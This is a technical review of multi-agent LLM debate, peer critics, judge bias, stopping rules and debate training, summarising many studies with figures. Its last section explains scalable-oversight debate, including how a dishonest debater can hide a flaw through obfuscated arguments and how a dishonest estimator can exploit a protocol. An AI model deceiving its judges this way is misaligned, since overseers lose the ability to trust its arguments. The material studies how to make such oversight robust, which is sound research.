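Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, examined which answers change during debate. Ten groups of three agents, drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and the weaker Mistral-7B, debated for two rounds on three tests. Debate lowered the accuracy of the group's vote in 21 of the 30 group-test combinations, including all ten on commonsense questions. Many of the changes in accuracy are smaller than the margin of error, but the largest exceed it.

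| Group | Test | Strongest member alone | Vote before debate | Vote after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Llama, two Mistral | MMLU | 55.6% | 40.0% | 28.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | Commonsense | 57.0% | 58.2% | 50.2% |
| Two GPT, one Mistral | Commonsense | 74.8% | 74.6% | 72.4% |
| One of each | MMLU | 82.6% | 57.8% | 63.4% |
| One GPT, two Llama | GSM8K | 93.2% | 88.4% | 92.8% |
| Two GPT, one Llama | GSM8K | 93.2% | 93.6% | 94.6% |

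Agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. They were most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer agreed with it, which Wynn and colleagues interpret as a sign of social pressure. The difficulty of the question could also explain this pattern, because on a hard question an agent is more likely to be the only one with the right answer and may be less sure of it.

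The researchers then tried to give the agents a stronger incentive to answer correctly. They told each agent in the prompt that it would receive a payoff of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that it should maximise its total. The agents did not switch from right to wrong answers significantly less often, and in many cases they did so more often.

This result suggests that a lack of incentive is not the main fault. An agent rewarded for correct answers still has to work out which answer is correct, and if it treats its peers' agreement as evidence, the reward gives it a reason to follow them. The result does not rule out that training on actual rewards would help, since the agents received only an instruction.

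### What revision does without peers

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested how much seeing peers' answers contributes to a debate, apart from the effect of rereading the question and revising. Ten copies of a small model answered each problem and revised their answers twice, and a vote decided the result. In debate, each agent read the reasoning of its nine peers. In self-correction, it received the same kind of instruction but saw only its own earlier answer. In a third condition, it read reasoning about unrelated problems.

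The tests were GSM-Hard, word problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions. The last two columns give damage and repair rates for individual agents, not for the group's vote.

| Test and model | Debate | Unrelated reasoning | Self-correction | Damage rate in debate | Repair rate in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% | 6.9% | 18.8% |
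| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% | 70.0% | 10.7% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% | 10.9% | 8.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% | 12.9% | 18.9% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 14.8% | 17.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% | 21.4% | 15.8% |

Self-correction beat debate in all six comparisons, though the two differences for Llama were not significant. On GSM-Hard, even reasoning about unrelated problems helped Qwen more than reasoning about the problem being solved.

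Ministral's 70% damage rate on GSM-Hard is the most striking figure but also the least reliable. Bertalanič and Fortuna limited each response on that test to 350 tokens, and their token counts imply that a Ministral agent averaged about 338 tokens in the last round of debate, compared with 253 in self-correction. Many of the debate responses were probably cut off before stating an answer. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's debate answers unusable, so the researchers raised it to 1,024 tokens. The damage rate on that test was 14.8%. They attribute much of Ministral's apparent decline to the limit.

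The Qwen result is more informative because individual agents did better after debate than after self-correction, but their vote did worse. On GSM-Hard, the average agent was right 56.1% of the time after debate and 54.0% after self-correction. Voting added 7.0 points to the accuracy of the self-correcting agents but only 2.7 to that of the debaters. After debate, 83.5% of agents agreed on the most common answer, compared with 73.0% after self-correction, so the debaters had fewer independent mistakes for a vote to cancel. Llama showed the same pattern, with the average agent 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after self-correction and the vote 1.7 points less accurate.

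Debate also used 2.2 to 3.4 times as many tokens as self-correction. All three models had 7 to 8 billion parameters, and none was trained to reason through long chains of thought, so stronger agents might make better use of each other's answers.

### Misleading evidence and visible suspects

Agents can also go wrong together because they rely on the same evidence. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave teams of three different models misleading evidence on questions about medicine and software security. They chose the cases so that half of the teams began with the right answer. After debate, 23.7% of those teams had switched to a wrong answer, while 4.7% of the teams that began wrong had switched to the right one. The overall error rate rose from 50.0% to 59.5%.

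The researchers set the starting rate and selected questions on which the evidence had already misled one of the models, so the figures describe a stress test rather than ordinary use. The figures still show that agreement is a limited check, because three agents that interpret the same misleading document add no new evidence about whether its conclusion is sound.

Sharing opinions can do similar damage when the evidence contains a conspicuous distraction. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to identify which part of their own system had caused a failure. In one test, the researchers planted a fault in one agent at a time in a twelve-agent trading system. The agents then voted privately under four conditions. The first three replayed the same sessions and changed only what the agents saw before voting, so comparing them isolates the effect of sharing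 unusually well.

| What each agent did before voting | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read its session log | 83% | 67% | 37% |
| Also wrote its own assessment | 85% | 83% | 67% |
| Also read every agent's assessment | 36% | 34% | 54% |
| Also questioned its peers | 67% | 48% | 50% |

Two of the models scored 49 points lower when agents read each other's assessments. The sessions contained a harmless oddity, a data feed that reported financial results from after the simulated date. Most agents mentioned it in their assessments, but when they voted independently, they usually named the agent responsible for the planted fault. After reading that many of their peers had flagged the analyst who used the feed, they added that analyst to their votes. Most votes still included the responsible agent, but the innocent analyst now had as much support as that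 agent, and the system often named the analyst instead.

The agents were supposed to identify what caused the failure, but the shared list of suspicions led them to report everything unusual in the session. With DeepSeek, the share of cases with a unanimous vote rose from zero to 55% as accuracy fell, so a person who took unanimity as a sign of reliability would have trusted the system more as it became less accurate. When agents questioned their peers, this reduced the agreement somewhat, but accuracy remained 17 to 35 points below that of the independent assessments.

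Dellibarda Varela and colleagues ran the same comparison on a medical rehabilitation system and on a general collection of agent failures. Sharing assessments again made the agents more unanimous, but it changed accuracy by at most about five points in either direction, and no change was significant. Neither test had a distraction as prominent as the data feed. Sharing is therefore most dangerous when something harmless looks suspicious to all the agents.

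### Errors in chains of dependent steps

Debaters answer the same question, so one agent's right answer can compensate for another's mistake. In many other systems, agents work on different parts of a task. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) notes that this provides no redundancy, because the result is right only if every part is right. If five agents each answer the same yes-or-no question with 95% accuracy and make independent errors, their majority is right 99.9% of the time. If the same five agents each handle a different step, all the steps are right only 77% of the time, and with ten steps this falls to 60%.

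When agents work in sequence, a later agent may also be unable to detect an earlier error. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes a pipeline of researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer in which each agent receives only the previous agent's text. In its example, the first agent gives a company's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The later agents build on this figure without access to the original documents, so the reviewer can confirm that the calculations are consistent with it but cannot tell that it is wrong.

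In response, the paper estimates how likely an error is to survive each stage and places checks accordingly. Suppose each of ten steps is right 95% of the time, so the whole chain is right 60% of the time. Adding a check after each step that catches and fixes 60% of the errors raises the chain's accuracy to 82%. If the checks also spoil 2% of correct outputs, it reaches only 67%, because the damage can occur at every step.

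The way agents are connected affects how errors spread, but studies differ on whether central coordination limits that spread. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fits a model like those used for epidemics to the spread of errors among agents. In the fitted model, an error eventually reaches every agent when a central agent passes messages on. When agents communicate directly, it spreads more slowly and eventually reaches 98.2% of them. By contrast, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked independently and their outputs were combined unchecked, compared with 4.4 when a coordinator checked the work.

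The two findings are compatible if the central agent's behavior matters more than its position. A coordinator that checks each message can stop an error before it reaches the other agents, while one that only forwards messages spreads the error to all of them. The factors of 17.2 and 4.4 come from records of the agents' work. They cannot be ratios of final error rates, because if a single agent fails 10% of its tasks, no system can fail 17 times as often.

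Kim, Gu and colleagues compared 260 combinations of model, task and system layout, giving each layout the same tools and computing budget. On financial analysis, where agents can research different parts of a question separately, centrally coordinated agents performed 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which every action depends on earlier ones, all the multi-agent layouts did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%.

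The researchers attribute much of that loss to dividing a fixed budget among agents and compressing what they know into messages, so the loss does not reflect the spread of errors alone. They also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That threshold may not carry over to other tasks, but the pattern is consistent with the repair-and-damage formula, in which a more accurate starting point leaves fewer wrong answers to repair and more correct ones to damage.

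### Protecting right answers during debate

Choi and colleagues tried to make right answers survive discussion by testing two rules. In one version of debate, an agent keeps its answer if that answer matches the previous round's majority. In the other, each agent adopts the majority answer with a probability of 30%. With five rounds of decentralised debate, these rules raised Qwen's average accuracy from 70.8% to 75.2% and 75.8% respectively. Both rules work by making debate behave more like a vote without debate, but neither reached that vote's 76.9% accuracy in any of the layouts or numbers of rounds they tried.

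A third version locked every correct answer in place and scored 82.9%. It cannot be used in practice because it requires the answer key, but it shows how much accuracy debate could gain if agents never abandoned a correct answer.

Other remedies are meant to give right answers more influence. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that weighting peers' answers by confidence raises belief in the right answer on average, provided that agents tend to be more confident when they are right. The paper also proposes starting with more varied answers, which improves the group's chance of success before the debate begins.

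The condition on confidence is hard to meet when small models state their confidence in words. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, Ministral agents reported an average confidence of 98.1% after debating GSM-Hard, though only 14.4% of them were right. Right agents were slightly more confident than wrong ones, but the gap was smaller after debate than after self-correction for all three models on both tests. If a system uses stated confidence at all, it would do better to record it before the agents read one another's answers.

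### When peer debate beats a vote

Debate can beat a vote when a minority has the right answer and can show why. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, divide the gain over a vote into three parts:

gain = H·R + M·I − V·L.

H is the share of questions on which at least one agent starts with the right answer but the first vote is wrong, and R is the share of those that debate corrects. M is the share of questions on which no agent starts with the right answer, and I is the share of those on which debate reaches it. V is the share of questions on which the first vote is right, and L is the share of those on which debate leads to a wrong answer.

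Suppose the agents' first vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, only a minority of agents is right on another 20, and no agent is right on the last 10. If debate corrects the vote on 30% of the 20, solves one of the 10 and makes 5% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 3.5 = 3.5 questions. If it makes 10% of the 70 wrong, the net gain is 6 + 1 − 7 = 0.

Zhao and colleagues found that debate had little advantage over a vote for Qwen2.5-3B but a lasting advantage for the newer Qwen3-4B. In their main comparison, Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% with debate and 71.6% with a vote over 20 separate answers, which used a similar amount of computation. Most of that lead came from 60 questions about morality, on which accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Without those questions, debate led by only 0.8 points. The researchers also built groups from slightly altered copies of a model, chosen because they solved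 different questions, and these groups outperformed ordinary debate.

The mixed groups in Wynn and colleagues' experiments gained in a similar way. In a group of one GPT-4o-mini and two Llama agents, the Llama agents could outvote the stronger model at first and then switch to its answer during the debate, which raised accuracy on GSM8K by 4.4 points. The group still scored slightly below GPT-4o-mini alone, so a developer who knew which model was strongest would have had no reason to hold the debate.

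Giving agents different roles may help even when they all use the same model. Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen roles such as doctor, psychologist and programmer. On professional medicine, decentralised debate scored 84.2% and a vote scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. Similar role-playing did not help on GSM8K, where the vote scored 93.7% and the best debate scored 89.0%.

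## What each agent sees and when the exchange stops

Copies of one model can reach different verdicts on the same answer because each copy's verdict depends on everything in its context. A critic's context may include earlier drafts, its own past reviews, the generator's reasoning and labels showing who wrote what. Any of these can help the critic find errors or bias its verdict. Each extra round adds more of this material, so deciding when to stop partly means deciding what the agents should see.

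### Critics with and without a history

ProofCouncil is a system for research mathematics that uses both kinds of critic. Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, describe a loop in which GPT-5.5 Pro plays the generator and, in separate conversations, the critics:

1. The generator writes or revises a proof and comments on what it has done.
2. A critic reads the proof and the comments, lists errors and gaps, and says whether the proof is complete. It keeps its earlier reviews for three rounds and then restarts without them.
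3. If this critic accepts the proof, a fresh critic with no history reviews it again.
4. The loop ends when the fresh critic also accepts and the generator considers the proof ready. Otherwise, it continues until it runs out of rounds, money or time.

*First Proof Second Batch* (2026), a benchmark of ten unpublished research problems, tested this system and three others. Expert referees judged its proofs of six problems correct, needing at most minor revisions. On another problem, the critic with a history accepted incomplete versions of the proof at seven iterations, but the fresh critic rejected all of them.

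Schmitt and colleagues conclude that independent review matters once a critic has a history. But no history was longer than three rounds, so the seven acceptances must have come from at least three separate conversations. The critic in the loop also read the generator's comments on each draft, while the fresh critic did not, and those comments may have been just as persuasive as the history.

On one problem in ProofCouncil, a critic accepted a proof that relied on a technical claim its references did not support, and the referees rejected the proof. On another, the critic rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions.

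Schmitt and colleagues later had GPT-5.5 Pro review the wrong proof again, giving it more material each time. When it had only the proof, it partly identified the weak point but asked for just minor revisions. After reading the human solution, it asked for major revisions, and after reading the referees' reports, it agreed that the central claim was unproved. The model could judge how serious the gap was once it was shown what a complete proof needed, though it may have deferred to the referees in the last review.

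A fresh critic is also unlikely to notice that the generator has misread the question if the critic misreads it the same way. In a separate trial on problems from working mathematicians, two of the 21 proofs that received feedback solved an easier problem than the one intended. In debates run by Elasky and colleagues, 85% to 100% of the reviews that wrongly endorsed an answer had checked it against the generator's interpretation of the problem instead of the problem itself.

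A history helps an agent follow up on earlier work. In *A-ProS* (2026), a study of program repair, keeping the full conversation cut one generator's rate of repeated errors from 41.8% to 11.8% and raised the number of problems it solved from 14 to 19 out of 47. *Opera* (2026) describes a critic for coding agents that keeps its earlier notes so it can check whether the agent has dealt with them. A separate call to the model reviews each new note before the agent sees it. ProofCouncil similarly uses one critic to follow the revisions and another to approve the result.

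*From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil passed nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch (results released in October 2026), while GPT-6 Astra passed seven. The scores don't show how much of ProofCouncil's lead came from the fresh critic.

### What extra rounds of review find

Song (2026), in *More Rounds, More Noise*, tested whether a second round of review finds more errors. Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Each review ran in a new session with no record of how the text was written. The table gives averages per text, combining the findings of both rounds.

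| What the critic read in round two | Planted errors found | False alarms | Repeated findings | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second round | 2.64 | 5.23 | 1.43 | 0.376 |
| The text and questions from round one | 2.96 | 9.17 | 3.27 | 0.293 |
| The text, the questions and an author's answers | 3.03 | 8.47 | 3.70 | 0.303 |
| The text alone | 3.10 | 9.70 | 5.60 | 0.263 |

A second round added roughly 8 to 12 false alarms for each extra planted error it found. Song attributes this to pressure to find something new, which leads a critic to invent problems once it has found the errors it can. This can't explain the last row, where the second critic received only the text, with no indication that a first review existed. A simpler explanation is that two reviews often find the same real errors but raise different false alarms, so pooling their findings adds mostly false alarms.

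The scoring also counts repeated findings as mistakes, which penalises two separate reviews the most. Without that penalty, F1 calculated from the table is about 0.41 for one round and 0.35 to 0.37 for two, so one round still does better, but by a smaller margin. When Song kept only the findings that at least two of three separate reviews agreed on, F1 was 0.393. This was the best result in the study, but it was only slightly better than one review and took three times the work.

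The extra material could also distract the critic. In a pilot, the critic had instructions to check the author's answers, and in one case three of its four new findings were complaints about those answers instead of the text. New instructions to focus on the text lowered the average number of false alarms only from 11.4 to 10.5.

A generator and critic may still need more than one round. The second review in Song's experiment covered the same unrevised text as the first, whereas ProofCouncil's critic reads a revised proof each time. Some of ProofCouncil's proofs seem to have needed several rounds of correction.

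Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026) first reported that a review in a fresh session beat every kind of review in the original session. An updated version excludes a run whose records Song could not verify. In that version, a fresh review still scored higher than a second review in the original session (an F1 of 28.6% against 21.7%), but its lead over a single self-review (27.1%) was no longer significant.

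*When Does a Second Model Help* (Song, 2026) no longer relies on the conclusions of either earlier report. One fresh review by the model that wrote the texts and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by the original model. The mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining different models.

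### Hiding who wrote what

In peer debate, an agent can usually tell which answer is its own. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measures how this affects disagreements between identical agents by comparing how often an agent switches to its peer's answer (conformity) with how often it repeats its own (obstinacy). The two rates should be about equal on average, because an identical peer's answer is as likely to be right as the agent's own.

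With labels, copies of Qwen2.5-32B answering medical questions adopted the peer's answer 80.0% of the time and kept their own 19.2% of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51.2% and 48.8%. Across 20 combinations of model and test, the labels shifted agents toward their peers' answers in 18 and toward their own in two.

The paper explains this with the belief counts from *Debate or Vote*, but lets an agent weight its peer's answer differently from its own. Suppose an agent has a count of 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one. It gives the right answer and its peer gives the wrong one. If each answer adds 1, the counts become 7 and 5, and the agent's belief in the right answer is 58%. If the peer's answer adds 3 instead, the counts become 7 and 7, and that belief is 50%. Without labels, the agent has no basis for weighting the two answers differently.

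Anonymity reduced harmful changes of answer more than it reduced corrections. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, the rate at which agents switched from a right answer to a peer's wrong one fell by 64.3%, while the rate at which they corrected a wrong answer fell by 14.9%. Anonymity did not always remove the imbalance between favoring a peer's answer and favoring one's own. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same questions, a 15.1-point gap in favor of the peer's answer became a 15.7-point gap in favor of the agent's own.

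Labels showing which agent wrote an answer are useful when one agent is known to be more reliable, because the others should then give its answers more weight. Removing them may not stop a model from favouring its own answers, because the text stays the same. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models checked answers to questions about medical images without being told which model had written them. Each was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models, even after adjusting for how easily each model's errors were accepted. The models may have recognised their own style or made the same mistake again when checking.

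### Withholding the generator's reasoning

The generator's reasoning gives a critic or judge specific steps to check, but it can also make them more likely to accept the answer, whether right or wrong. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 models judged answers to questions about images. Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers and 23.3% of right ones. When each answer came with a plain explanation, those rates fell to 29.7% and 12.6%. Explanations written to be persuasive had about the same effect as plain ones.

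The judges had become more willing to accept any answer, but their ability to tell right from wrong had barely changed. Cai and colleagues measure that ability with

d′ = z(share of wrong answers rejected) − z(share of right answers rejected),

where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. The average shares above give a d′ of 0.54 without explanations and 0.61 with them.

Whether to withhold the explanation therefore depends partly on how often the generator is right. With an explanation, the judges accepted 10.7 more of every 100 right answers and 12.7 more of every 100 wrong ones. At those rates, showing the explanation increases the number of correct verdicts if more than about 54% of the answers are right. Withholding it may still be safer when accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

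The results behind these averages varied by judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Telling judges to be cautious, or to solve the question first, gave limited and inconsistent protection.

Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) found the same dependence on the generator's accuracy in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*. On factual questions where only 23.2% of the answers were right, showing the judge, Qwen3-8B, the generator's reasoning lowered its share of correct verdicts from 58.2% to 33.2%. On GSM8K, where 94.0% of the answers were right, it raised that share from 75.2% to 94.6%, because the judge accepted 99% of the answers after seeing the reasoning.

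With the reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's share of correct verdicts on the factual questions rose from 75.8% to 84.0%, but the reported counts imply that its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. By those counts, the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 29% to 8%, while the share of right answers it rejected rose from 9% to 44%. Most of the answers were wrong, so a stricter judge would give more correct verdicts even if it were no better at telling right from wrong.

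A system can also withhold the source documents from the critic. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) reads a draft without them, so it can't overlook a gap in the draft by filling it in from the sources. It also can't tell when the draft misreports a source, so that needs a separate check.

### Stopping when the agents agree

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds. It makes compute use predictable, but easy questions get as many rounds as hard ones, and the exchange may continue after the answers have started to get worse. Stopping when all the agents agree saves rounds on easy questions, but it also ends the exchange when peers converge on a wrong answer or when a reviewer and critic agree without enough evidence.

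In *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025) stop the debate when opinions have settled, even if some agents still disagree. Seven copies of a model debate a set of questions, and after each round the researchers count how many copies are right on each question. They fit a distribution to these counts and stop once the largest gap between its cumulative curve and the previous round's (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) stays below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

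This rule stopped debates after two to eight rounds, with accuracy at most about one point lower than after ten rounds. But it needs the correct answers to count how many agents are right, so it can be used to set the number of rounds on a test set but not to monitor a debate on a new question.

The counts also show that settled opinion is poor evidence of a right answer. On one test, most groups had either no correct agents or seven by the second round, so the agents agreed whether they were right or wrong. On BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, the rule stopped the Llama-3.1-8B debate after seven rounds at 73.7% accuracy. Three more rounds would have raised accuracy only to 74.0%. A plain vote without debate scored 81.8%, so the agents had settled on worse answers than they started with.

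### A sequential test for stopping

Morandi (2026), in *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, uses Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, or SPRT, which collects evidence until it clearly favors one of two hypotheses. Here the hypotheses are that the agents have converged and that they haven't. The test needs the following inputs:

- a score *s* from 0 to 1 after each round, in which a judge model rates how closely the agents agree
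- two probability curves estimated from past debates, *f*₁ for scores when agents have converged and *f*₀ for scores when they haven't
- two acceptable error rates, α for declaring convergence too soon and β for missing it
- a maximum number of rounds

After each round, the test adds log(*f*₁(*s*)/*f*₀(*s*)) to a running total. The result is consensus if the total reaches log((1 − β)/α) and no consensus if it falls to log(β/(1 − α)). With both error rates, α and β, at 5%, the thresholds are +2.94 and −2.94. At either threshold, the scores so far are 19 times as probable under one hypothesis as under the other.

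In Morandi's worked example, *f*₁ has a mean of 0.67 and *f*₀ a mean of 0.37. A score of 0.85 adds 4.71, so the debate stops after one round with a consensus. A score of 0.20 subtracts 3.93, so the debate stops without a consensus. A score of 0.65 adds only 1.50, so the debate continues. If the next score is 0.70, it adds 2.14, and the total of 3.64 is enough to stop the debate.

The paper's most favorable results come from a simulation with no language models. With the curves from the example, which Morandi chose to give a planned number of rounds, the test stopped after 2.38 rounds on average and was right 98.3% of the time about whether the agents had converged. In the same simulation, stopping when the score barely changed between rounds did no better than chance, but each score was drawn independently of the last, so a stable score could not carry any information.

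Morandi also ran real debates between GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 200 questions from each test.

| Test | Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average rounds | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Vote without debate | 99.0% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| GSM8K | Five rounds | 99.0% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| GSM8K | SPRT | 97.0% | 1.01 | 4.06 |
| MMLU | Vote without debate | 94.4% | 1.00 | 3.00 |
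| MMLU | Five rounds | 93.8% | 5.00 | 15.00 |
| MMLU | SPRT | 94.2% | 7.99 | 31.96 |

None of the differences in accuracy is significant. On GSM8K, the SPRT avoided most of the computation of a five-round debate, but a vote without debate used even less. On MMLU, debates with the SPRT reached the eight-round limit on 99.5% of the questions.

For these debates, Morandi fitted the two curves to right and wrong final answers, so that the test would stop a debate only when the agreement was useful. On MMLU, the average agreement score was 0.93 when the final answer was right and 0.95 when it was wrong. These scores were too close to distinguish the two cases, so the running total hardly changed. The calibration also used little data, only 40 questions per benchmark. At the accuracy these models reached, only two or three of the MMLU answers and perhaps one of the GSM8K answers would have been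 wrong.

### Stopping when a fresh critic accepts

ProofCouncil's rule tests the answer rather than agreement among agents, but repeated attempts make it less reliable. Suppose a fresh critic wrongly accepts an incomplete proof 10% of the time. If the generator submits seven incomplete drafts and the critic's errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. Requiring two independent fresh critics to accept the same draft would cut that to 7%, but copies of one model would probably share some errors, so the reduction would be smaller.

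A system that waits for acceptance also needs a limit on rounds, cost or time, because a critic may never accept a sound answer. It also needs a rule for what to do with the last draft when it reaches that limit. ProofCouncil submitted a proof that its critic had rejected at every stage, and the referees found it correct.

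## Training models to debate before a judge

Training on a judge's rulings can make the generator and the critic better at the task or better at exploiting the judge's flaws. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate training in 2018, they gave a mathematical argument that honest debaters win. Other researchers have since found a gap in that argument and tried to close it. In 2026, several groups trained language models to debate.

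### Following one disputed step

The debate is a zero-sum game, so whatever one agent gains, the other loses. Irving and colleagues explain with a dispute about prime numbers why the judge might need to check only a tiny part of an argument. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13):

1. Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range. She says four primes up to 8 and three from 9 to 16.
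2. Bob disputes the second half. Alice says one from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16.
3. Bob disputes 13 to 16. Alice says one in 13 and 14, and one in 15 and 16.
4. Bob disputes the last pair. Alice says that 15 is prime.
5. The judge finds that 15 is 3 × 5, and Bob wins.

Each split halves the range, so a dispute about the first billion numbers would take about 30 splits. The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test one number at the end. If Alice starts with the right total, she can answer every challenge truthfully and Bob cannot win.

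*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes the same narrowing for a large change to a program. The critic claims that one function returns a wrong value, the generator traces the function, and the critic disputes one step of the trace. Eventually the judge only has to check which version of a library is installed.

Irving and colleagues state the general result in terms of complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time (time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length) can use debate to settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomial memory and unlimited time. Without debate, the same judge could settle only questions whose answers come with a short proof.

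The theorem assumes optimal play and a judge who rules correctly on the last step. It also assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, because Bob can pick out the false half only if he knows the true count for each half. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect trained models to match it fully. They also warn that training could be unstable. Agents might learn to be honest, forget how to answer lies, and then start losing to lies again.

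### Flaws that neither debater can find

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Bob can quickly test the number and show that it is not prime, but the test does not reveal its factors, and no one knows a fast way to find them.

Alice divides all the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which. Whichever range he picks, Alice divides it into ten more and repeats the claim. If an argument has one flaw and each claim splits into ten subclaims at each of six levels, a debater who picks at random finds the flaw once in a million debates.

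This is the obfuscated arguments problem. In this example, Bob could probably persuade the judge by explaining the fast test. The problem is harder when the honest argument is also long and complicated, because whether an argument is sound or flawed, the judge hears one debater say that every step holds and the other say that some step must be wrong. A judge who rejects every argument of this kind also rejects many sound ones. Beth Barnes and colleagues found in 2020 that people could build obfuscated arguments for wrong answers to physics questions.

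Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had avoided the problem in 2024 by requiring the debater to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For the program above, the generator would have to document how every piece of code works and why. This makes flaws easier to find but gives up the main advantage of debate, which is that nobody has to write or read the full argument.

### Making the critic give probabilities

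The newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice breaks the argument for her answer into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for them.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
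4. Alice breaks that subclaim down further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply that his earlier probability was wrong in the direction Alice predicted, she earns a reward in proportion to the error. If it was wrong in the other direction, she loses the same amount.
5. The process repeats until the last round, when the judge's ruling takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

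Suppose Alice presents ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% probability of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and the judge rules on that subclaim. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so her expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. It is also zero if she says that 90% is too high, so she no longer gains anything by hiding the flaw. If Alice did know where the flaw was, Bob would be able to find out, because the proof lets him consult her strategy. Such access would be realistic if both debaters were copies of one model.

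A dishonest Bob can use the same strategy against a sound argument. If all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion needs every one, Bob can insist that one is false, say he doesn't know which, and again give each a 90% probability of being true. His conclusion is completely wrong, but each of his probabilities is off by only 0.1, so Alice earns little for exposing him.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in its subclaims' probabilities can change the conclusion's probability by at most ρε. The argument with ten essential subclaims has a ρ of 10. Suppose instead that 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. To cast doubt on that majority, Bob has to claim that five of the 20 are wrong, so he has to give each of the 20 a 25% chance of being wrong. This argument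 has a ρ of 4, and Bob's false estimates are easier to punish.

If Alice's argument is stable and she can answer every question about it, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by being honest, where d is the depth of the debate. Whatever she does, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly. Developers could therefore use her average reward to tell whether training had worked. At a depth of 3, the minimum expected reward for honesty is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10, so training on less stable arguments would need many more debates to produce a useful signal.

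Many true arguments are unstable, including most mathematical proofs, in which a single wrong step can ruin the conclusion. The protocol gives no answer for these arguments. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) notes that this makes the protocol less useful but does not make it approve false answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical subclaims by computer and using debate for questions that depend on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

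Bob's side of the guarantee is weak in practice because the bound on his computation includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level. This factor is 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. The procedure for constructing him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it on the questions people would want a debate to settle.

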